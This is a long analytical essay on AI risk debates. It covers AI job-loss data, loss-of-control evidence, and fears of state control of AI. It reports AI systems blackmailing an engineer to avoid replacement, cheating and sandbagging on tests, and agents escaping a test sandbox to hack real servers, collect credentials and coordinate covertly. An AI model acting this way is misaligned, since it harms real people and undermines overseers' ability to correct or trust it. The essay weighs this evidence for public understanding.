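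Other results suggest causes other than AI. *Class of 2026* (2026), from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, shows that unemployment has risen over the past three years among young people both with and without degrees, although those without degrees are much less exposed to AI. A study summarised in Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* found that job advertisements in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

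Studies that observe which firms use AI could be more conclusive, but their results so far conflict. Meng and Chen cite one that found slower junior hiring at American firms that adopted AI, and another that linked the coding assistant Copilot to more hiring of entry-level software engineers.

### The figures at the end of 2026

| | November 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 4.5% | 4.0% |
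| Unemployed people | 7.8 million | 6.9 million |
| Employed people | 163.8 million | 163.6 million |
| Labour force | 171.5 million | 170.5 million |
| Unemployment rate of graduates aged 25 and over | 2.9% | 2.4% |

The fall in unemployment is not proof that all is well, because the number of people with jobs also fell, by about 120,000 over the year (third row). Unemployment fell because a million people left the labour force. That doesn't mean AI is responsible. The share of adults in the labour force has hardly changed since January, and a technology that spreads gradually would not be expected to do its damage in two months and then stop.

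Payrolls shrank by 6,000 in November, after growing by an average of 67,000 a month over the previous year. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) suggests that employers may be holding back because of high interest rates and inflation. Economists still expect interest rates to rise again, according to Global News' *U.S. saw surprise November job losses as economists still expect rate hike* (2026), and another rise would make AI's effect harder to isolate in 2027.

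New graduates are doing worse than these totals suggest. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper published in September, finds that among graduates of the most AI-exposed college majors, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13%. Earnings fell partly because some graduates took jobs in lower-paying sectors. At the end of 2025, 5.6% of recent graduates aged 22 to 27 were unemployed, compared with 4.2% of all workers, according to Federal Reserve Bank of New York figures in JBizNews' *AI Job Losses Show Up in Federal Data as Washington Scrambles for a Response*.

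The data contradict any claim that mass unemployment has already begun. They don't yet contradict the forecast, which has three and a half years to run, but unemployment has moved further from the predicted level. The forecast about entry-level jobs is closer to the evidence. If the payroll gap kept widening by about four points a year, as it did last year, it would reach roughly 36% by May 2030. That is well below the forecast of half, and the gap measures how far young workers have fallen behind their peers, not how many jobs have disappeared. Faster AI progress could widen the gap more quickly.

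The data also count against the broadest version of the objection, that fears about jobs are just another panic. Several independent sources find that young people are doing worse in occupations exposed to AI, and AI remains a plausible cause. Critics can argue more credibly that the harm so far is narrow and slow, and that nobody has separated AI's effect from that of other causes.

### Is job loss a catastrophe?

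Unemployment of 20% would be a disaster for millions of families, but not by itself a catastrophic risk. About a quarter of American workers were unemployed in 1933, and the country's institutions survived. Amodei's scenario also includes rapid growth, which would give the government far more money to help people than it had in the Depression.

His second argument does lead towards catastrophe. He told Axios that democracy depends on ordinary people having leverage because they create economic value. Governments need workers to pay taxes and staff the economy, and workers can strike. A ruler who could run the economy with machines would have less reason to listen to anyone, which would remove one of the checks on stable totalitarianism. Because this is a warning about concentrated power, many people who fear government control have reason to take it seriously. But this scenario would require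 machines to replace far more human labour than any study has found.

The remedies also differ. Amodei has suggested wage insurance, a basic income and a "token tax" of perhaps 3% of AI companies' revenue from each use of a model. These could be expensive or badly designed, but none requires surveillance or a licence to train a model, and a legislature can repeal a tax. In the earlier inequality, *C* is modest and mostly reversible, so acting can be justified even if *p* is not very high.

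Grouping job loss with extinction is therefore misleading. It makes a labour-market problem sound like a threat to human survival, and it leads people to mistake a good jobs report for evidence about biological weapons or loss of control. The warnings share only an assumption about how quickly AI will have its effects. If AI keeps getting more capable and employers still find little work they can hand over to it, forecasters who expect every other effect to arrive quickly will need to justify that expectation.

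## Loss-of-control and cyberattack warnings, 2025 to 2026

Nobody publishes official figures on loss of control. Most of the evidence comes from experiments, many of them run by AI companies. Critics object that researchers stage the experiments to produce alarming behaviour, and that companies announce the results when they have a new model to sell.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a system card describing a test in which the model often tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. In *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, Goldman (2025) wondered what to call it when a $60 billion company launches a product and announces such a result, but argued for disclosing and explaining these findings.

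The timing of the warnings is weak evidence that they are a sales tactic. If a company tests each model before release and publishes the results with it, its warnings will always coincide with its launches. If it published them months later, customers would be using the model in the meantime without knowing the results. The complaint about staging is more serious.

### The blackmail experiment

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* describes the experiment in full. A model played "Alex", an AI agent that read all the email at a fictional company and could send messages without approval. Its instructions were to serve American interests. It learned from the emails that the company was turning towards a global outlook, that a new model with different goals would replace it that day, and that Kyle, the executive in charge of the replacement, was having an affair.

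The researchers ruled out other options by writing emails which implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the board was unreachable, and that any successor would do the same. They ran the scenario 100 times on each of 16 models from several companies, then repeated it without the instruction about American interests and with a replacement model that shared Alex's goals. The table shows how often seven of the models tried blackmail.

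| Model | Conflicting goal and threat of replacement | Threat of replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% |

When the researchers removed both the conflict and the threat, no model blackmailed anyone.

Anthropic concluded that safety training did not reliably prevent such behaviour, and advised caution about giving models sensitive information with little supervision. It said it knew of no case outside experiments and did not expect the scenarios to be common. It also acknowledged that presenting the affair and the replacement together may have led the models to act as if they were expected to use everything they had read.

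David Sacks was much harsher in a 2026 television interview, reported in Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios*. He said the researchers had revised the prompt more than 200 times to get a "headline-grabbing result" and had left blackmail as the only logical choice. He argued that the AI was following a form of instruction, not scheming, and that a year later nobody had seen such behaviour "in the wild".

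Sacks was right about the method. Anthropic's account confirms that researchers kept revising the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave more often, though it doesn't give the number of revisions. The 96% blackmail rate therefore comes from one of the worst situations the researchers could devise, and is almost useless for estimating how often an AI office assistant would blackmail its boss. But the researchers did not tune the prompts on GPT-4.1 or Grok, which still committed blackmail in 80% of runs.

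His claim about instructions fits some models better than others. If the models were only obeying the order to serve American interests, removing it should have stopped the blackmail. It did for GPT-4.1 and almost did for Claude Sonnet 3.7, but Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate only fell from 96% to 86%. When Anthropic told Opus 4 not to use people's personal affairs as leverage, the model still did so in 37% of runs, which obedience to instructions can't easily explain.

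The models may also have recognised a test and played along. Anthropic instructed Opus 4 to assess, before acting, whether it was in an evaluation. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where its output described the situation as real, and in 6.5% of the runs where its output described the situation as a test. Artificial tests may understate the problem if these descriptions are reliable, but Anthropic doubts that they are, because a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produces its answer.

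In May 2026 Anthropic announced that it had fixed the blackmail behaviour, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's researchers found that training a model directly on cases similar to the test improved its score on that test but not on separate audits, so a low blackmail rate is not enough to show that a model is safe. A high rate is also not enough to show that a model is unsafe if the prompts were written to produce blackmail.

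### What the ape-language research got wrong

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) made the scholarly version of the objection. The researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models for danger. They compared research on "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that people did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

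Those attempts began with remarkable stories, such as that of a chimpanzee named Washoe who saw a swan and signed "water bird". The excitement ended when the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and counted the signs. He found that trainers had been giving unconscious cues, and that Nim may just have made signs for food and tickles until somebody gave him what he wanted.

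Summerfield and colleagues found similar faults in the AI research, including a reliance on anecdote. In one famous story, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker through the odd-jobs website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep bots out, and pretended to be blind so that the worker would help. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested the website and did the browsing.

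Summerfield and colleagues also objected to missing or unsuitable control conditions. In a study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, researchers instructed models to give wrong answers and the models did, which could simply show that models follow instructions. In another study, researchers reported that models cheated at chess, but their definition of cheating included moves that were merely unexpected. Summerfield and colleagues accepted the finding for OpenAI's o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its games.

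A related complaint was that the researchers had no clear theory of what would count as scheming, so their evidence for it could rest largely on a sinister interpretation of the model's behavior. A model told both to finish its task at all costs and to shut down will sometimes do one and sometimes the other. It might waver in the same way between conflicting instructions about which dessert to recommend, which nobody would call a threat to humanity.

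Finally, they criticised describing models in human terms. One paper used forms of the word "pretending" 137 times about a model, although a model can play many roles and may have no identity of its own behind them. Playing a gangster well does not make an actor likely to commit crimes.

The complaint about controls applies only partly to the blackmail experiment, which had a control condition showing that the threat and the conflicting goal caused the blackmail. But Anthropic had no comparison with equally strong pressure and a harmless subject, like the desserts. That comparison could have distinguished the model's tendency to protect itself from a tendency to finish whatever story the prompt had begun.

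Another reply is that these experiments test whether a behaviour is possible, and one clear case is enough to establish that. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* goes further and argues that researchers' inability to explain or reliably prevent the behaviour is itself an urgent warning. That inability is a reason to keep studying the behaviour, but not knowing its cause doesn't make a catastrophe more likely.

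The comparison with actors is also limited, because a stage gun fires blanks but an AI agent playing a role may have a real email account. It can harm someone even if it has no beliefs or desires. Summerfield and colleagues might well agree, since they wrote that they wanted better evidence because they took the danger seriously. METR tried to be more systematic in its June 2026 progress report, which rates incidents by how far an agent went beyond its user's limits and how deceptive it was. The rating still depends on whether the agent exceeded those limits "knowingly", which is the kind of judgement that Summerfield and colleagues distrust.

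### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Warnings about cyberattacks met the same suspicion. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because it was good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Critics called this marketing, arguing that a company advertises its product's abilities by calling it too dangerous to sell. Some had said the same when OpenAI withheld GPT-2.

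Sacks had made the general charge six months earlier, when he accused Anthropic of fear-mongering for commercial gain. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, called that "a convenient line" for people who want AI to advance faster. Amodei later gave the opposite account of the company's interests in a reply to a critic, counting the delay of Mythos among safety measures that had been "very costly to us commercially". Mowshowitz (2026), who reproduces the reply in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that these measures cost Anthropic a lot, but thinks other legitimate considerations compelled it to act in several cases.

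A restricted release loses sales and attracts attention, so it is consistent with either motive. A more useful question is whether the abilities were real. If Anthropic had been exaggerating every danger for publicity, it would probably also have made frightening claims about biology, but in its tests, every plan that people wrote with Mythos Preview's help contained critical errors.

The later evidence mostly concerns other models, but it supports Anthropic's claim about hacking. In January 2026, three months before the restricted release, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real company's systems during a test. Anthropic only discovered this in August, so the incident could not have been part of a launch campaign.

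AISI, which does not sell models, then tested the stronger Claude Mythos 5. It asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with the usual cyber safeguards switched off and internet access deliberately left on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges that in nine of 43 runs, about one in five, the model went beyond the simulation and took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI's researchers had previously warned against anecdotal evidence, and here the institute reported how often the behaviour occurred.

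None of this shows that restricting Mythos Preview prevented an attack. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. If they do, a restricted release mainly gives defenders time to fix their software.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The strongest evidence against the charge of staging came from a test that went wrong. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI system had broken into its servers, but it did not know whose model was responsible. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 21 July OpenAI said its own models were responsible for the breach.

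OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test in which OpenAI measured how well several models could hack. The models had reduced safeguards and ran in an environment designed to keep them offline. Many copies worked as separate agents. They found ways to leave messages for one another, reached the internet, and searched other companies' systems for answers to the test. They ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and obtained some private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. An unreleased research model did most of this.

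The agents were trying to cheat. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. Most agents already had the right answer, but they had read that the test also checked how a solver found it, so they kept going. OpenAI's version had no such check, and the break-in did not improve the agents' scores.

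OpenAI had designed the test and lowered the safeguards, so a critic can still call the setting artificial. But nobody had written a break-in into the scenario or revised a prompt until one happened, and the victim, Hugging Face, was a real company. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI had connected it to its own models, so OpenAI didn't choose when the news came out. In July OpenAI published much less than Hugging Face did (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). In its fuller account in August, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and mentioned a forthcoming model, which might make a cynic suspicious. However, OpenAI had also quarantined the research model and delayed its most advanced reinforcement-learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. A company that only wanted publicity would be unlikely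 to delay its own research.

The damage was far from catastrophic. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets. The Record reported that Hugging Face's chief executive believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

OpenAI's staff did stop the agents once they understood what was going on, so this was not loss of control in the full sense either. But they took a long time to understand it. In late May, one team noticed agents exchanging messages and getting online. In early July the agents caused an outage, which security staff fixed without understanding its cause. The agents were back online by 8 July, and 11 more days passed before an alert led to a proper investigation. People who rely on switching off a dangerous system have to assume that someone will notice in time.

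The incident also bears on the dispute over whether AI systems would seek power. According to OpenAI, some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting credentials and access that might be useful to the group. This behavior fits, on a small scale, the argument that almost any goal gives a system a reason to gather resources. Collecting passwords to pass a test is far from disempowering humanity, so the incident supports only the first part of the argument that Thorstad attacked.

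Summerfield and colleagues had compared Nim's frantic signing to "reward hacking", in which an AI system earns its reward in a way its designers did not intend. OpenAI uses the same term for its agents' cheating. The dull explanation therefore seems largely correct here, but it isn't reassuring, because Hugging Face had to rebuild compromised machines even though the intruders may have broken in only for a test score.

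### Four incidents involving Claude

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases, including the one from January, in which Claude models entered real companies' systems during tests. An outside firm had built the tests and mistakenly left them connected to the internet. Claude had been told it was in a simulation and offline, so these cases are weaker evidence of misbehaviour than the break-in at Hugging Face, where some agents described their own actions as "arguably unauthorized" in their written reasoning.

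A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. A sceptic can fairly point out that such incidents are rare, although in most of those transcripts the model had no opportunity to break into anything. The first search, of 141,000 transcripts, had also missed one of the four incidents.

Anthropic played these incidents down at first. Mowshowitz repeats a critic's complaint that the company told Congress they were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later retreated from this. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed both poor security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. An AI company may want its products to sound powerful, but the charge of threat inflation overlooks that it also has a reason to understate some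 dangers, because it doesn't want to explain to legislators why its products broke into someone's computers.

### METR's review

In August 2026 Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), a long assessment of the risk from its own models. It raised its rating for the risk of misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions in a high-stakes setting, from "very low" to "low", as *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, points out. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe and widespread misalignment would probably have come to light, and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model did misbehave.

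Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published in October. They agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one. They put much less weight on Anthropic's training and safeguards. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

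Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither, and the reviewers say their conclusions did not change.

A sceptic can cite the review because an evaluator that worries about these dangers looked at some of the most capable models in the world, after a summer of break-ins, and still judged the risk of catastrophe to be low. A worried reader can cite it because the main reason for that judgement is temporary. Both readings are accurate, and a little arithmetic shows how they fit together. Let *k* be the chance that a model is able to cause a catastrophe, and *m* the chance that an able model would try to and that nobody would stop it. Then

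*p* = *k* × *m*

Suppose the evidence about training and safeguards is so poor that *m* could be anything from 1% to 30%. These numbers are only illustrative.

| Chance that the model is able (*k*) | Lowest *p* | Highest *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 15% |

While *k* is small, *p* is small whatever the value of *m*, so poor evidence about *m* matters little. Once *k* is large, *p* depends almost entirely on *m*. A sceptic who expects *k* to stay low has to explain why capabilities would stop rising, and one who expects *m* to be low needs better evidence than Anthropic gave METR.

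The judgement also applies to particular models at a particular time. In November METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered the danger that AI would speed up AI research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 four days after the review.

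## The case that state control is the greater danger, 2023 to 2026

As AI models become more capable, governments will have more reason to take control of the technology, and some critics fear government control more than the models themselves. They argue that a stronger AI would be more dangerous in the hands of a ruler as well as a criminal.

### Howard's dilemma

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, gave the fullest early version of this argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He was responding to a white paper that proposed safety standards for frontier models, and possibly licences to develop them. Many of its authors had links to OpenAI and Google.

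Howard argued that strict rules on AI models would do the most harm in the situation meant to justify them. If AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, the rules would leave it in the hands of the few organisations permitted to build it. If AI stops improving before it becomes overwhelmingly powerful, the rules would be unnecessary, because ordinary liability law can deal with misuse.

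Howard's reasoning about the second future starts from the fact that a frontier model is a general-purpose tool, like a computer or a pen, so no developer can guarantee that nobody will do harm with it. A regulator who demands that guarantee has to keep the public away from the model itself and allow only a filtered service, such as ChatGPT. The company's own staff can still use the unfiltered model, retrain it and build its successor with it, so their lead grows. Ambitious people would then steal a model, spend the roughly $100 million that training one cost in 2023, or seek jobs in the companies and government departments that control access. He thought a licensing board might become the most powerful group in the world.

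He also thought governments could not enforce such rules without watching private computers, since people can pool the graphics chips in their gaming machines to train a model over the internet. This objection is weak against rules for the largest training runs, which need data centres, but stronger against a permanent ban on some dangerous ability. Suppose training a model with that ability costs $100 million today, and the price falls tenfold every two years. It would cost $1 million after four years and $10,000 after eight. To enforce the ban, a government would eventually have to inspect homes as well as data centres.

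Howard's dilemma leaves out models that could help someone start a pandemic but are not powerful enough to make their owners rulers. Rules on access to such models could prevent great harm without creating a new elite. Later events have also weakened two of his supporting claims. He told regulators "We have time", citing an estimate that the chance of transformative general AI by 2043 was below 1%. That estimate is hard to defend after the advances of 2026. He also argued that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. But the Hugging Face break-in happened during an internal test, before OpenAI had released the main model involved, so a rule that applied only on public release would have come too late.

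### Buterin's search for defences without a centre

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, takes the risk of superintelligence more seriously than most critics of regulation do. His alternative, restated in *d/acc* (2025), is to speed up technologies that protect people without increasing the power of a central authority. The abbreviation stands for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. Buterin imagines an outbreak in 2042 in which people own pocket air testers, filter the air indoors and can look up open-source instructions for a vaccine. The disease dies out because enough of them wear masks and stay at home when a tester beeps.

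Buterin thinks free societies do best where defence is easy. He expects constant danger if attack is easy, until somebody offers protection and then stays in charge permanently. An open race to build AI, with no particular effort on defence, could therefore produce the dictatorship its supporters want to avoid.

He has two main doubts about safety laws. Governments usually exempt their own armed forces, which he considers the most likely source of a disaster involving superintelligence. Lawmakers also write rules around current technology. California's SB 1047 determined which models to cover partly by training cost, and soon afterwards the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for about $6 million, far below the bill's threshold.

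Buterin still saw a role for government. If superintelligence might be five years away, he would begin with legal liability for harm, preferably for users but also for the companies that build and offer AI. He would even consider making the owners of equipment liable if an AI hijacked it, to give them a reason to secure it. If liability were not enough, he would want the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed an approval each week. The approval would cover every chip or none, so nobody could use it to punish one company or country.

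This design is a serious attempt to remove a large share of the risk (a high *r*) while keeping the harm done by the remedy low (a low *C*). It still centralizes a great deal of power, because any one of the three bodies could shut down most of the world's AI by refusing to sign.

### How AI could strengthen a ruler

In June 2026 David Sacks attacked Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to give the federal government half of the big AI companies. According to Ma, Sacks warned that conservatives who fear a central bank digital currency should worry even more about a central government AI. Sacks described several powers that such a system would give officials.

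The number of people available to watch and listen has always limited mass surveillance. If a government recorded 100 million adults for 16 hours a day, it would need 200 million people working eight-hour shifts to listen to all of it. Software that understands speech removes this limit, so a government could examine everyone instead of choosing suspects.

Sacks also predicted that AI would "curate reality" and rewrite history. A chatbot can leave out a fact or change the emphasis in a private conversation, and because no two users see the same text, they are less likely to notice than if a censor had deleted an article. Howard had made a similar point about any state or company that owns a model through which most people get their information. This power depends on people having few other sources. Anyone who can put the same question to a rival chatbot, or to an open-weight model on their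 own computer, could catch the omission.

Officials could also make benefits depend on what Sacks called "approved behavior". They would need to combine records that different agencies now keep separately and have AI check each person's conduct before paying a pension or renewing a permit. Individual checks on that scale used to be too expensive. In a democracy the larger obstacles are legal, and AI makes removing them more tempting.

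The most dangerous change might be the loss of people who can refuse an order. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, considers AI that surpasses top human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. Its summary points out that even dictators now depend on soldiers to fight and on civil servants to run the government. Soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can stall or leak. Machines that always obey would remove that restraint. They would also deal with a weakness Caplan found in past dictatorships, the need to find loyal successors and subordinates.

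In this argument, safety rules are how a government might acquire these powers. In a post that Marcus quotes, Sacks replied to the Pope's warnings about AI by asking how to stop governments from abusing "sweeping power over AI development in the name of safety". Officials would not need to start with bad intentions. In *Locked Down*, Leicht describes American officials' moves in 2026 as mostly improvised and often half reversed, but thinks that some part usually remains and that each step leaves information more controlled and power more concentrated.

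However, a licence alone does not let officials spy on anyone. They would also have to pressure companies into changing their models or handing over data, and courts, legislators and the companies would have to let them. Each step is possible, but a critic who treats them as automatic is making the kind of worst-case argument that Kaufmann listed among the signs of threat inflation.

### What Chinese police bought after protests

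Some of the best evidence that AI strengthens rulers comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examines whether local police bought more facial recognition after unrest, and whether the technology worked. It combines news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with records of almost three million government contracts and the output of 7,837 facial-recognition companies.

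They compared each prefecture (a large local district) with itself over time, allowing for changes that affected the whole country. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, police contracts for facial recognition rose by 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. In raw numbers, that is about 18 more incidents and about 0.7 more contracts.

Something else, such as a local economic boom, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. The economists therefore predicted local unrest mainly from weather conditions, such as thunder and rain, on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China. Weather affects whether people gather but gives the police no obvious direct reason to buy software. The estimated effect was larger with this method, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

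To find out whether the technology suppressed unrest, they looked at weather that usually makes unrest more likely. Such weather increased unrest less where the police already had more facial recognition. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference, so the cause is probably policing rather than a general difference between richer and poorer places. Police forces that bought more AI also went on to hire fewer staff and shifted towards skilled desk jobs, an early and partial version of the replacement that Davidson and colleagues fear.

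The purchases also strengthened the industry. Within two years of winning its first police contract in an area with recent unrest, a company produced about 49% more software, including products for commercial customers. Its chance of starting to export tripled. Beraja and colleagues call the relationship mutually reinforcing, because spending on repression funds innovation that makes repression more effective.

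They don't think AI is the main source of China's political stability. Their data end in 2020, before chatbots, and cover a state that was authoritarian long before it installed the cameras. The study is therefore good evidence that AI can help an existing autocracy keep control, but much weaker evidence that AI would turn a democracy into an autocracy.

Chinese police bought facial recognition from a large commercial industry and did not need a safety law to get it. Their spending also improved the industry's products. This is a problem for critics who trust the market to keep AI out of the state's hands, because a lightly regulated industry offers little protection against a government that is one of its best customers.

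### Risk researchers with the same fear

People who warn about AI catastrophe have studied this danger in more detail than most of their critics. In a post announcing *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson wrote that the risk of people using AI to stage a coup was comparable in importance to the risk of an AI takeover, and much more neglected. According to the report, such a coup is possible even in established democracies.

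*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, describes three routes to a coup. Plotters could take over a country's existing armed forces, a private group could build its own force of machines, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle checks and balances. The plotters might rely on secret loyalties, which are instructions hidden in an AI system during development so that it serves one person while appearing to serve everyone. A government that put such a system in charge of its weapons might not know whose orders the system would follow.

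The two fears can also combine. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *AI-enabled coups* argued that anyone using AI to seize power would have to trust the AI with the job and couldn't easily use people to keep it in check. That would give a misaligned system its best opportunity to take power for itself.

Davidson and colleagues recommend some measures that libertarians would like. They say governments should buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, adopt principles for their own use of AI, and never be the only ones with access to the strongest models. But they also want governments to increase their oversight of AI developers, because a company's leaders could stage a coup too. Howard and Sacks worry about much the same concentration of power but want less oversight.

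On 26 January 2026 Dario Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of about 20,000 words. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, reported its warning that AI would "test who we are as a species". One of the main dangers it described was that authoritarian states such as China, or even democracies, could use AI to seize power. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence* highlights his image of "millions or billions of fully automated armed drones". Amodei called for transparency laws and export controls. The library's reviewer objects that he treats the commercial race as a force of nature, even though leaders like him chose to join it.

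So the charge that safety advocates overlook tyranny is mistaken, at least about these two. A fairer charge is that they trust governments to supervise companies more than the critics do. Amodei also has an obvious interest in remedies that leave private companies building the technology.

### Marcus and the companies

Marcus replied to Sacks that "unelected private companies" already have the power to censor, surveil and control citizens. He thought Sacks had the solution backwards, because leaving the companies alone would keep these powers outside democratic control.

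A company can't imprison its critics, and its customers can leave, so its power is usually less dangerous than a state's. That difference shrinks if one or two companies supply the AI that everyone else depends on. Marcus has a stronger case when he asks for some public check on companies than when he implies that corporate and state power are alike.

He also complained that the United States was punishing companies for refusing to let the government use their systems for surveillance. If he is right, Sacks has less reason to believe that blocking safety laws will prevent government control, since officials were applying pressure without such a law. But this is also a problem for Marcus, because a government willing to punish a company over surveillance would have more power over it if the company also needed a government licence.

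### Too powerful to distribute, too powerful to centralise

Howard wants everyone to have access to the full power of AI. He argues that most people would use it to create and protect, and that security researchers with full access would find dangers that a few company employees would miss. But according to a reader's summary, *Dario Amodei's 《The Adolescence of Technology》*, Amodei's essay argues that wide release gives malicious people large-scale offensive abilities at very low cost, and that attack is often easier to automate than defence.

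Both can be right, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that each year one user in ten million would use an open-weight model to commit mass murder. With a million users, the chance of at least one such attack in a year is about 10%. With 100 million users, it is almost certain. Now suppose that only three organisations hold the model, and each has a 3% chance per year of using it to seize power. The chance that at least one does so in a year is about 9%. The overall risk can therefore be high either when many people each pose a tiny risk or when a few organisations each pose a larger one.

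Better defences can make wide access to AI less dangerous. If they stopped 99 of every 100 attacks, 100 million users would be no more dangerous than a million were before. This is the best argument for Buterin's programme, and it suggests that how widely AI is made available should depend on the field. Defenders can often patch software within days of learning about a flaw, so wide access to AI that finds flaws may help them, but they can't develop and distribute a vaccine that quickly.

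Whether power would stay distributed is a separate problem. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin explained that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratio between the leader and the others stays the same. If growth itself speeds up as AI improves, a small lead widens. Suppose the growth rate is proportional to the level of ability. An AI that starts at level *x*₀ then reaches, after *t* years,

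*x*(*t*) = *x*₀ / (1 − *x*₀*t*)

The table follows two developers, one of which starts 10% ahead.

| Years | Leader | Follower | Leader's advantage | Advantage under exponential growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 0.8 | 9.2 | 5.0 | 1.8 times | 1.1 times |
| 0.9 | 110 | 10 | 11 times | 1.1 times |

The formula makes the leader's ability infinite within days of the last row, which can't happen. Shortages of chips or good ideas would slow growth, as Thorstad expects, and followers can copy or steal the leader's work. But if growth accelerates for long enough, an unregulated market could concentrate power as much as a state monopoly would, with a company in charge. Anyone who wants AI to stay distributed would then need a way to restrain the leader, and people usually look to a government for that.

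### From disclosure to a state monopoly

"Government control" covers measures that give officials very different amounts of power, so the argument applies to some much better than to others.

| Control | What the government gains | How far the argument applies |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure rules | Information that the public receives too | Hardly at all |
| Testing | Early knowledge of dangerous abilities | Somewhat, mainly if the results stay secret |
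| Licensing | A veto over who may build or release a model | Strongly, if officials have wide discretion |
| Ownership | Dividends, and perhaps votes | Strongly with votes, weakly without |
| State monopoly | Sole use of the strongest models | Fully |

Howard supports disclosure. He compares information about how developers built a model to a nutrition label. He would require safety audits in some cases, and would have anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure disclose it. Disclosure may also protect people from the state, because a published account of a model's training makes it harder to hide a secret loyalty in the model.

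Government testing is more mixed. Testers would be among the first to learn that a model can break into other countries' computers, and their government's intelligence services might rather use that ability than warn anyone. Publishing the results once defenders have had time to act would reduce this danger. A test that developers must pass before releasing a model works as a licence.

A licence gives officials leverage over matters unrelated to safety. An official who disliked a chatbot's answers about the president could find a reason to delay its next version, and the company might change the answers without a written order. Fixed criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal to the courts would limit this leverage, so a narrow licence for the few largest developers is much less threatening than the board Howard feared.

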